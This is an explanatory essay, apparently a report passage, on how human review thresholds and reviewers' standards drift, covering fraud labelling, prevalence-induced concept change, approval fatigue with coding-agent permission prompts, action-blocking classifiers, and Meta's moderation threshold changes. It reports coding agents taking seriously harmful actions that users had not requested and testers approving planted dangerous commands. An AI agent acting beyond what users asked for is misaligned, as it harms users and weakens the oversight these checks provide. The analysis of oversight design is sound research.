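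Investigators can also label a new fraud when it hits the same cards as a known one, because they usually check a card's other recent payments after finding a fraud, including payments the model scored as safe. Suppose five of the cards they catch each day for the known fraud also have a fraudulent payment to one of the small shops. Within two weeks they will have labelled 70 shop frauds, and a model trained only on recent verdicts will score such payments highly. If the company pools these 70 labels with 1,330 unchecked shop payments counted as clean, they will barely raise the score. If the new fraud uses different cards, these checks won't find it.

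The third source is investigators who look beyond the queue. At companies like Booking.com, they search for new fraud trends and follow up complaints to customer service. When they find a new attack, they can write a rule that catches it until the model has learned to. If the rule sends the payments to review, it produces labels for a kind of case that the model would never have picked. But the investigators have to discover the attack first, and an overloaded team doesn't have time for that. The labels are also only as reliable as the investigators' judgement, which can shift too.

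## How reviewers' own standards move

An operator usually sets a review threshold from reviewers' verdicts on past cases. Suppose a platform wants a person to see a post if at least 10% of posts with its score break the rules. In spring, reviewers find violations in 5% of posts scored 40, 10% of posts scored 50 and 20% of posts scored 60, so the operator sends posts that score 50 or more to review. By autumn, reviewers have started to count more borderline posts as violations, and they now find violations in 10%, 20% and 35% of posts with those scores. The operator lowers the threshold to 40, although neither the posts nor the model has changed.

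If reviewers had instead become more lenient and the spring figures had halved, the threshold would have risen to 60, and the system would have cleared posts that people used to check.

### When clear cases become rare

People can change their standard simply because they see fewer clear cases. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reported seven experiments on this. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue half of the range. This share stayed at 50% for one group, but for the other it fell in steps after the first 200 dots and was 6% for the last 650.

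The first group judged colours the same way at the end as at the start. The second group ended up calling dots in the middle of the range blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other six experiments varied the design:

| Change to the design | People | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that blue dots would become less common | 39 | widened |
| Instruction to stay consistent, for some with a bonus | 91 | widened |
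| Sudden fall from 50% to 6% | 37 | widened |
| Rise from 6% to 50% | 22 | narrowed |
| Threatening faces instead of blue dots | 48 | widened |
| Unethical research proposals instead of blue dots | 84 | widened |

People offered a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent shifted somewhat less than people who had no instructions. The instruction without a bonus didn't reduce the shift.

The experiment with research proposals most resembles review work. Students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals, which other people had rated in advance. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give participants a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching. When clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

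One explanation is range-frequency theory, which Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), describe. According to this theory, people judge a case partly by its position between the most extreme cases they have seen and partly by its rank among recent cases:

judgement = *w* × position in range + (1 − *w*) × rank

A dot in the exact middle of the colour range has a position of 0.5. When half the dots come from the blue half of the range, its rank, meaning the share of dots more purple than it, is also 0.5. When only 6% do, its rank rises to 0.94. If position and rank are weighted equally, the dot's judged blueness rises from 0.50 to 0.72, although its colour has not changed.

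### Why feedback reverses the effect

Research on visual search has long found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In one simulated baggage check, people missed a considerably larger share of guns and knives when 2% of bags contained a weapon than when 50% did. Trained airport screeners and radiologists show the effect too.

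Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the direction of the shift depends largely on whether people learn if they were right. They repeated the dot experiment online and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Each person did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without. Among the 51 people in the analysis, the category of blue narrowed with feedback and widened without it. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so the shift was in the point at which they called a dot blue.

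Lyu and colleagues suggest that people correct whatever they can observe. Suppose a person gets 10% of targets and 10% of other cases wrong. If 50 of 100 cases are targets, the person learns from feedback that they made five misses and five false alarms. If only 10 are targets, they learn of one miss and nine false alarms, and the obvious correction is to say "yes" less often. Without feedback, they notice only that they now say "yes" 18 times in 100 instead of 50. They may suspect they have started to overlook targets, and say "yes" more often to compensate.

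A second experiment, with 48 people and rounded or bumpy shapes instead of colours, gave the same result with feedback. Without feedback, the category widened only for people who hadn't yet done the feedback round. Those who had kept the narrower standard, so practice with feedback may have a lasting effect, at least within one session. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) extended the comparison to visual search, where people looked for a T among Ls. The 106 people given feedback missed more targets when targets were rare. The 98 people without feedback missed about as many as before but raised more false alarms.

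These results come from laboratory experiments, so applying them to review queues is an inference. A content moderator rarely learns whether a verdict was right. If violations become rarer, the moderator will probably start to count more borderline posts as violations, so the reported number will fall by less than the true number. A fraud investigator who soon hears from cardholders will probably shift the other way as fraud becomes rarer, and approve a larger share of the fraudulent payments that still reach the queue.

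Reviewers with and without feedback both respond to how common exceptions are in the queue, which depends on the review threshold. Lowering a threshold like Stripe's from 65 to 55 brings in many innocent cases, so exceptions become a smaller share of the queue even if their overall rate hasn't changed. Reviewers without feedback should then widen their definition of an exception, which makes the lower threshold look more productive than it is. Reviewers with feedback should narrow it, and the operator may conclude that the extra reviews were a waste.

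Most working queues fall between these two conditions, because feedback is late and covers only some cases. Lyu and colleagues point out that nobody knows how people respond to such feedback. It is also often lopsided. A moderator hears about wrongly removed posts when users appeal but may hear nothing about harmful posts left up, and this alone could push the moderator's standard towards leaving more posts up.

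### How well the laboratory results hold up

Attempts to replicate the widening effect have had mixed results. Lyu and colleagues found it with online participants, and *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two more experiments in which colour judgements shifted. But in March 2026, LukasRoeseler reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change*, on FORRT, a website where researchers propose replications, that a student's attempt to repeat the first dot experiment online had failed. Reanalysis of the original data reproduced the published result.

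In 2024, Clearer Thinking, which reruns published psychology experiments, repeated one about body size. The original found that young women called more middling bodies overweight after seeing more and more thin ones. With 201 women instead of the original 419, the effect was in the same direction but much smaller and not statistically significant. The test was weak because it rarely showed participants the bodies whose classification was most likely to change. The original researchers said in a response published by Clearer Thinking (2024) that the two sets of results followed a very similar pattern.

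The size of the effect probably also depends on who is judging and what they know. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues found that older adults were less susceptible than younger ones. Lyu and colleagues cite a study of fingerprint examiners. When matches were rare, the examiners missed more of them if they got feedback, but showed no shift in either direction if they didn't. Professional reviewers with a written policy may be steadier than students judging dots. Review work goes on for months, though, and none of these experiments lasted that long.

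A model used as a reviewer may drift in a different direction from people. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. In a later test, it identified only 61% of the items in the rare category, though nearly all the items it assigned to that category belonged there. It had been trained with correct labels, so the result resembles what people do when they get feedback. The network is far too simple to predict how a modern language model would behave as a reviewer.

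### Tired reviewers and rules that adapt to them

Standards can also move within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. The radiologists wrongly flagged 17% of the normal cases early in the morning and 28% late in the morning.

Mou and colleagues also looked at people who had labelled everyday photographs for a public dataset. They found nine who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. These nine were selected because their accuracy fell, so they show that such declines happen but not how often.

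Earlier work on learning to defer mostly treats the expert's accuracy as fixed. Mou and colleagues let it change with time *t* and send a case to the person if

*P*ₜ(person is right | case) ≥ *P*(model is right | case)

Suppose a reviewer is right about 95% of cases in the morning and 80% by late afternoon. A case on which the model is 90% likely to be right should go to the reviewer in the morning, but the model should decide it alone in the late afternoon. This is a deliberate change in the threshold for human review, from 95% model confidence to 80%.

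The system estimates the expert's current accuracy using a neural network with a memory of earlier cases. During training, the network receives feedback at every step on whether the expert was right, but in use it receives this feedback only for the cases the system deferred to the expert.

Mou and colleagues tested the method with simulated experts. For photographs, the experts followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators, and the method beat a deferral rule that ignored time by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, though the smallest was too uncertain to count as an improvement. For hate speech, the researchers invented three experts: one whose accuracy fell steadily, one who improved at first and then tired, and one who improved with practice. The gains with these experts were between 0.9 and 1.4 points.

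In a third test, on chest X-rays, a simulated radiologist became less accurate with fatigue over each working day. The average AUC rose from 0.792 to 0.836 for general patients and from 0.774 to 0.806 for emergency patients. These gains are probably larger than a hospital would see, because the researchers exaggerated the decline to make the methods easier to compare. The simulated experts' accuracy also depended only on the time, whereas real fatigue may affect hard cases more.

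Feedback helped less than the method's design might suggest. Withholding all of it in the photograph test reduced performance by at most 0.36 points, because the system had already learned each expert's usual pattern in training. Feedback helped more, by up to 0.58 points, when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

Learning only from deferred cases has the same problem as learning only from escalated fraud. Once the system classifies a reviewer as tired and stops sending them cases, it gets no evidence that they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to the reviewer to check. Someone must still establish whether the reviewer was right, which in content moderation usually means asking another reviewer, whose standard may also have moved.

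The method also gives the model more control when a reviewer is tired. That is sensible if the model's confidence is still calibrated. If the model has drifted at the same time, people will see fewer of its mistakes just when it is making more. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this loss of oversight as a risk. Shorter shifts would avoid the problem, but they cost money.

### Following the model's suggestion

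Reviewers rarely judge a case without a hint from the model. They may see its score or its proposed decision, and even if they see neither, they know that something flagged the case for review. The study of flagged edits found that highlighting a Wikipedia edit made it look worse to moderators than a nearly identical edit without a highlight.

This deference distorts the figures an operator uses to set thresholds. Suppose a model labels 1,000 posts as violations and is right about 600. Independent reviewers would report a precision of 60%. If reviewers accept half of the 400 wrong labels, they report 80%, and the next model learns from 200 false examples of violations. The operator may then think it is safe to lower the threshold for automatic removal.

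Deference to the model can also hide missed exceptions. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 cases that the model marked as probably fine, and 50 are exceptions. If reviewers accept the model's opinion on half of the 50, the operator will believe that 2.5% of such cases need review when the true figure is 5%, and may start clearing them automatically. The reviewers' agreement looks like confirmation that the model is right. The operator could measure how much of that agreement comes from deference by hiding the model's opinion from a random half of the reviewers.

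### When people work out their criteria by grading

A standard can also change because reviewers have learned something. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in a study of people who graded the outputs of language models. People need criteria before they can grade, but they also discover their criteria by grading. A reviewer who starts by rewarding concise answers may notice after grading 20 that the short ones leave out a necessary warning, and start marking those down. Some criteria in the study depended on the particular outputs people saw, so nobody could have written a complete list in advance.

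The software company Cursor ran into the same problem when it built a classifier to decide which of a coding agent's actions to stop. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that their team labelled 6,122 actions, mostly to learn what normal work looks like, and kept revising its policy as it went. Each time the team changed the categories of behaviour that the classifier had to recognise, it had to relabel or rebuild the test set to avoid testing the classifier against a policy it had abandoned.

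Gomes and McPeak also ran the same cases through the classifier repeatedly. If it allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they usually found that the policy or prompt was too vague, and they tightened it. When human reviewers disagree about a case, it may likewise be because the policy doesn't cover it.

A revised standard may well be better than the old one, but mixing verdicts made under both makes the results misleading. Suppose reviewers called 10% of posts at a certain score violations under the old policy and 20% under the new one. An operator who pools equal numbers of old and new verdicts gets 15%, which is wrong under either policy. Recording the policy version with each verdict would let the operator separate them, but it wouldn't help when reviewers changed their minds without noticing. Mou and colleagues cite research on hate speech in which annotators' judgements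 shifted from one labelling session to the next.

### Approving what AI agents do

People who use AI agents often review the agents' actions themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could approve each request or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind. The same person therefore reviewed the actions and controlled which ones needed review.

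Claude Code users accept 93% of requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, or 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic attributes the high rates to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

Automatic approval is also more common among experienced users. Figures that Anthropic published in February 2026, summarised by jc-aiwiki, show it rising from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reproduced by The Greek Courier, Anthropic's researchers interpret the gradual rise as a "steady accumulation of trust", but add that some users may just be adjusting the settings to their taste. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions,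 which would raise the figure even if nobody changed their habits.

This trust is arguably justified. Most commands are routine, so approving nearly all of them may be correct. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users did (about 9% compared with 5%), which suggests that they had stopped checking each step in advance and instead watched the work and stepped in when something looked wrong. Users still rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

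The approval rate can't show whether users' decisions are right. If 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, a careful user who rejects those 10 and 290 harmless ones has an approval rate of 97%. A careless user who approves all 10 dangerous requests and rejects 300 harmless ones has the same rate.

Anthropic ran an experiment that does distinguish them. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

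Habits formed during the session can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why five in six testers approved the dangerous command even near the start. Some may have already had the habit. Others may not have cared, since a bad command in the test environment could not damage anything of their own. People probably take more care with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default.

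Its evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, however, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The permission rules that users write are harder to defend as justified trust. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without asking, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules were almost as broad, such as one that allows any Python program. A user who is tired of approving harmless Python scripts may write that rule without realising that it also lets the agent run,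 without asking, a script that deletes a database.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default on most of its plans and set it to ignore the broadest of these rules. The agent goes back to asking the user after the classifier has blocked it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. Cursor has made its own classifier the default for new users, and reports that about 7% of chats using it are interrupted at least once. Users of both products should therefore see fewer requests, and a larger share of those requests should deserve a refusal. Neither company has published a test of whether people read these rarer requests more carefully.

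The old approvals are still a poor guide to which requests people need to see. An operator who treated them as careful decisions would conclude that 97% of requests were unnecessary and stop sending most of them. If real users behave like the testers, the dropped requests would include many dangerous commands that somebody approved without reading.

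## When platforms move their moderation thresholds

Meta has twice made large, deliberate changes to its moderation thresholds. In October 2023 it lowered some of them after the Hamas attack on Israel, and in January 2025 it raised many. It has since published several kinds of figures on its moderation mistakes, and these figures are easy to misread.

### How a post reaches a reviewer

According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company's software may remove a post that it rates as almost certain to break the rules, and it queues less certain cases for human review. Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) reports that most removals happen automatically.

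Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them harmless. Meta now ranks reported and flagged posts together, so a report no longer guarantees that a person will look at the post. Software settles the reports it can analyse. Since 2025, Meta has also used language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models are highly confident that nothing is wrong with them.

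The thresholds that Meta and the press discuss are nearly always those for automatic removal. Moving one affects human review only indirectly. Suppose a platform removes posts that score 90 or above and sends posts between 60 and 90 to reviewers. On one day 1,000 posts score 90 or above, 2,000 score between 75 and 90, and 4,000 score between 60 and 75, so reviewers get 6,000. If the platform lowers the removal threshold to 75, its software removes 3,000 posts and reviewers get 4,000. A person will then see one of the 2,000 posts that scored between 75 and 90 only if its author appeals and the appeal reaches a person. If authors appeal 5% of these removals, people will see at most 100 of the posts.

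Raising the removal threshold can send more posts to reviewers, but only if the platform queues the posts it no longer removes instead of leaving them up. Outsiders can't tell from the removal threshold alone which posts people review, and Meta doesn't publish its threshold for review. The Oversight Board, a body Meta created to rule on disputed moderation decisions, asked the company to explain how it sets the thresholds for taking no action, queueing a post and removing it. Meta marked the request as complete in late 2024 after revising several public pages. The page it cites first describes the possible outcomes but gives no threshold and no method for choosing one.

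### The emergency thresholds of October 2023

After the attack of 7 October 2023, violent and graphic posts surged on Facebook and Instagram. Meta responded by lowering the confidence its software needed to remove posts from Israel and Gaza, in every language, according to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*. The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes* reports that the change covered Meta's policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment.

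One purpose was to catch violations that Meta had too few reviewers to check. Because of the shortage, Meta removed more posts without human review, whereas in the queue-length models described earlier, a shortage lets more cases pass without review. When Meta's software removed a video for matching one already judged to break the rules, the company withheld the "strike" that would normally count towards the user's suspension, to reduce the effect of mistakes.

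Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta first lowered its threshold for offensive Instagram comments from 80% to 40% across a region that included Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories. Violent comments fell elsewhere but kept coming from the Palestinian territories, so Meta lowered the threshold to 25% for Palestinians only. A post by one of the Journal's reporters about *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) confirms both changes and that the second applied only in the Palestinian territories.

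A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more Palestinian comments broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold to get the same results as in other places. A surge in violations can justify a lower threshold. If violating comments become six times as common relative to other comments, and both kinds otherwise look the same as before, a comment with a stated 40% chance of breaking the rules has a true chance of 80%, by the odds formula for a changed base rate. Violating comments would have to become twelve times as common for a stated 25% to mean a true 80%.

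Ynetnews mentions a five- to tenfold increase in comments across the region. If this refers to violating comments, the 40% threshold required about as much evidence of a violation as the old one. The 25% threshold probably required less, unless the increase was larger in the Palestinian territories. If there was no increase and the scores were calibrated, three in four comments right at the 25% threshold would not have broken the rules.

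The calculation also assumes that the scores were accurate, which is doubtful because Meta's tools had trouble with Palestinian Arabic. According to the BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*, a Meta engineer warned at the time that the change might introduce a new bias against Palestinian users. Meta confirmed the change to the BBC and defended it as a response to a spike in hateful content.

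### An appeal that no person read

In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video filmed after an apparent strike at or near Gaza City's Al-Shifa Hospital. It showed dead and injured people, including children, and the caption condemned the attack. Meta's software removed the video under its rules on graphic content. Nobody at Meta had looked at the post when the software rejected the user's appeal. The software did so because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rules.

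Meta's staff examined the video only after the Oversight Board chose the case. They couldn't tell whether it showed internal organs, which the rules forbid. They concluded that even if it did, it should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had posted it to raise awareness. An appeal process that depends on a classifier's confidence can't correct mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence.

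The Forward attributes the removal to the lowered threshold. The Oversight Board concludes more cautiously that the lower threshold may have made matters worse. Since the classifiers rejected the appeal with high confidence, the software might well have removed the video under the old threshold too. The Board also found that Meta's systems seemed unable to put a warning screen on a graphic video posted to condemn violence, and that it was unclear whether they could send such a video to a reviewer. If they couldn't, restoring the old threshold would not have sent this kind of post to human review.

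Other users couldn't appeal at all. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of what it considered censorship and found that the appeal mechanism had malfunctioned in over 300. Nearly all the cases presumably came from people who felt wronged, and the organisation acknowledges that they may not be representative, so they can't be used to estimate how often the mechanism malfunctioned overall.

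### When the thresholds went back up

Meta described the lower thresholds as temporary, but by 11 December 2023, more than nine weeks after the attack, it hadn't restored them. Meta had chosen to lower them, but as the war changed, the same thresholds began to catch different posts. The Board pointed out that in October Meta had to deal with attackers who broadcast their own atrocities. In November journalists had little access to Gaza, and ordinary users' videos were an important source of news.

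It is still unclear when Meta raised the thresholds again. In its human rights report for 2023, Meta (2024) called such measures "time-bound" and acknowledged that lower thresholds can limit discussion of important events, but gave no end date. In December 2024 Meta told the BBC that it had reversed the changes from the start of the war, without saying when. The human rights report for 2024, which Meta (2025) published a year later, has one sentence about ending the "temporary product changes introduced in 2023", with no date or mention of thresholds. Meta most likely restored the thresholds between December 2023 and December 2024. There would be a record if it had set an expiry date in October 2023.

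### Higher thresholds in January 2025

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that filters across its platforms would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). The filters would concentrate on illegal and severe violations. For lesser ones, Meta would generally wait until somebody reported a post.

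Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how, in the United States, Meta audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more information, and raised removal thresholds. In some cases Meta also began to require several layers of review before a removal.

Waiting for reports changes which violations Meta finds. A filter that scans every post can catch an insult that nobody reports. Somebody has to see a post, object to it and bother to report it, so abuse in a group whose members all enjoy it may go unreported. Reports that arrive join the ranked queue, where minor violations have low priority. The change therefore affects both what is removed automatically and what reviewers see, although Meta hasn't published how the number of posts they review has changed.

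### How mistakes can fall by 90%

Meta has reported the results in several different units:

| Period | Reported result |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10% to 20% of removals may have been mistaken |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by half since late 2024 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | weekly mistakes worldwide down by more than 90% since January |
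| Third quarter of 2025 | precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram |
| End of June 2026 | precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram |

The second-quarter figure is from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), and the latest precision figure is from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta first reported the 90% fall with its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* summarises it. Precision here is the share of removals, both automatic and human, that were correct, so it doesn't describe the posts sent to review.

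A fall of 90% in mistakes sounds far larger than a rise in precision from somewhere between 80% and 90% to about 90%. Both can be true because

mistakes = removals × (1 − precision)

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts a day and 15% of the removals are wrong, or 150 mistakes. Later it removes 150 posts a day and 10% are wrong, or 15 mistakes. Mistakes have fallen by 90%, mostly because the platform removes fewer posts. The share of removals that are wrong has fallen by only a third.

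Meta's own figures imply something similar. If 10% to 20% of removals were mistaken in December 2024 and about 10% were in the third quarter of 2025, mistakes could have fallen by 90% only if removals fell by 80% to 90%. This estimate is rough because the figures don't cover quite the same removals. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* says removals fell by up to 50% in early 2025, when Meta reported that US mistakes had halved.

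Meta's December 2024 estimate and its later mistake counts may cover different sets of removals. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta counted about 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or roughly four million a week. If that was a tenth of the earlier level, Meta had been making about 40 million mistakes a week. At an error rate of 10% to 20%, it would have been removing 29 to 58 million posts a day, yet in December 2024 it described its removals only as "millions" a day. Spam may explain the gap, because the December estimate left out Meta's action against large spam attacks, while Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) gives spam as an example of what the mistake count includes.

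The number of wrongful removals can also rise while precision stays the same. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that number more than doubled in the last quarter of 2025 while the rate of mistakes held steady, so total removals must also have roughly doubled. If this is the same number that had fallen by 90%, it ended the year about 80% below its January level.

Meta also reported, as quoted by Social Media Today, that it had wrongly removed fewer than 0.1% of all posts. This figure is nearly useless for measuring accuracy because the denominator is hundreds of billions of posts, most of which were never in question. If Meta had removed 50 million posts, all of them wrongly, the figure would still have been under 0.1%.

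Precision is the more useful measure, but it depends on human judgment. Meta has reviewers label a sample of its removals. Sometimes two reviewers label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta acknowledges that reviewers make mistakes and that the measure doesn't yet cover every kind of removal. If the reviewers' standard changes, measured precision will change too.

### What the platform left up

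In the example above, correct removals fell from 850 a day to 135. The other 715 may have stayed online, or people may have posted fewer violations. Precision can't show which happened, because it measures only what the platform removed.

Meta measures what it missed by prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) recommends it as the best measure of how safe the platform is. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) explains that prevalence includes violations that no classifier detected and no user reported. These are the main omission in figures from the review queue.

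When Meta raised its thresholds, prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. This is reasonable evidence that many of the abandoned removals had done little good. Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the exception, and its increases add up:

| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content |
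|---|---|
| Fourth of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% |
| First of 2025 | about 0.09% |
| Fourth of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |

Prevalence roughly tripled in a year and a half, from about 6 or 7 views in 10,000 to about 20. Meta attributed the first increase partly to its own work on reducing mistakes and the latest one to world events. Both explanations are plausible, and prevalence alone can't distinguish between them. If people post twice as much graphic content and the platform catches the same share, prevalence doubles even though recall hasn't changed.

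The trend also calls for caution because Meta measures violations against its current rules, some of which it relaxed in January 2025. Posts that the rules now allow no longer count, so prevalence can fall or stay level while users see more of what the old rules prohibited. In its report on late 2025, Meta also announced that it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. The 2026 figures may therefore be measured differently, though graphic content had already more than doubled before that change.

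### Language models take over the queue

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would move to "AI-first" enforcement wherever its new systems consistently did better than the old ones in tests. In Meta's early results, one system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports of accounts impersonating well-known people fell by 80%.

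These are large improvements, but Meta chose which ones to publish and gave no totals. Stopping 5,000 scam attempts is impressive if there are 6,000 a day, but much less so if there are a million. The average improvements are smaller. Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). If reviewers get 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, the models would get 87 wrong. If reviewers catch 700 of 1,000 violations, the models would catch 770.

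By June 2026, language models had replaced people for about half of review requests. Wallace, citing the Financial Times, reports a target of 90% or more for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites the same newspaper but applies the 90% to all review work. Either way, a case that meets the criterion for review may now go to a second model instead of a person, so the number of cases people see can fall by half without any change to the criterion.

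*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, quotes Meta employees who call the remaining moderation groups "skeleton teams" after layoffs that cut some by half or two-thirds. The employees also say the tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and quickly remove legitimate posts. Meta responded by citing its 13% and 10% test results.

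Both accounts may be accurate. An average over all decisions mostly reflects the most common kinds of case, so a model can beat reviewers overall and still do worse than they do in a language with little traffic. Meta would need reviewers who know that language to find out whether this is happening. It compares its models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment and promises to keep checking accuracy afterwards. Those later checks will be harder with teams a third of their former size.

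Overall precision, at 91% to 92%, was no worse in mid-2026 than in the autumn of 2025. But Meta warns that platform-wide precision mostly reflects the areas where it removes the most, such as spam. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many a month. Some of that increase could come from more people hearing of the group and reporting to it. Even if the whole increase is real, a few hundred accounts would make no visible difference to a measure that covers hundreds of millions of removals.

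### The restrictions of autumn 2026

Several mistakes in autumn 2026 became public because they affected influential people. In Brazil, President Lula's re-election campaign complained to the electoral court on 10 October that Meta was restricting its reach and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally. Meta denied treating them differently and blamed technical errors. The electoral prosecutor's office replied that the errors varied by candidate, which it thought undermined Meta's explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. Lula won the runoff, and by early November the court hadn't decided whether to fine Meta.

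In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest coalition, on 17 October, in the middle of its national day of action. The account was down for about 90 minutes, and its administrators couldn't get in for several hours. Meta's spokesman first said that the account had been far more active than normal. A day later he said instead that security software had caught an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Meta also blamed its systems for mistakenly taking down the page of a Senate candidate in Florida.

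These cases are weak evidence against the new AI reviewers, though people have cited them as such. According to both of Meta's explanations, No Kings lost its account because its activity looked automated or abnormal, not because a language model misjudged a post. One complaint in Brazil was about automatic translation, which turned "future prisoner" into "future president" in comments about Bolsonaro. Meta's explanations may be wrong or incomplete, and Wallace reports that they satisfied few of the people affected. But the No Kings case does show a badly chosen escalation criterion. A protest group's activity will look most abnormal on a day of national protest, which is also when a wrongful suspension does the most damage, so a person should have checked before Meta suspended the account.

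### Who still gets a person

Meta listed 17 measures for the Brazilian court, including a promise of human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. This escalation criterion depends on who owns the account, regardless of the score. Meta has used similar criteria before. For Mexico's 2024 elections, it gave more than 3,000 candidates extra protection, such as enrolling them in "cross-check", a programme to prevent mistaken removals, or securing their accounts against hackers.

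Ordinary users depend mainly on appeals. People still decide appeals over disabled accounts. The March 2026 plan still lets users appeal the removal of a single post, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will read the appeal.

According to a case summary in CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, Meta has also had a separate queue for removals it suspects were wrong. The system ranks posts by the sensitivity of the topic, the probability of a mistake, potential views and the identity of the person or group sharing them. A user with few followers starts near the bottom on the last two. Reviewers look at the queued posts only if capacity allows.

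Appeals could also help outsiders judge the removal thresholds. The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish the number of automatic removals under each rule and the share that people later reversed. At the end of 2024, Meta was still working on a version to share confidentially with the Board. In early 2025, Meta reported that appeals and restored posts had both fallen after it raised its thresholds. This is consistent with fewer mistakes, but removing less content would also reduce both numbers.

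Even complete figures on reversals can understate how often removals are wrong. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts, 50 authors appeal, and reviewers restore 25 of the posts. The error rate is then at least 2.5%, assuming the reviewers were right, but it could be much higher, because nobody checked the other 950. If a classifier decides the appeals using the same confidence score that led to the removals, it may restore almost nothing, even if many of the 1,000 removals were mistakes.

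## Measuring what the criterion misses

In the earlier example, a system clears 98,500 of its 100,000 daily cases. World A has 100 exceptions among the cleared cases and world B has 400, but the counts from the review queue are the same in both. The operator needs people to review some of the cleared cases to find out which world it is in.

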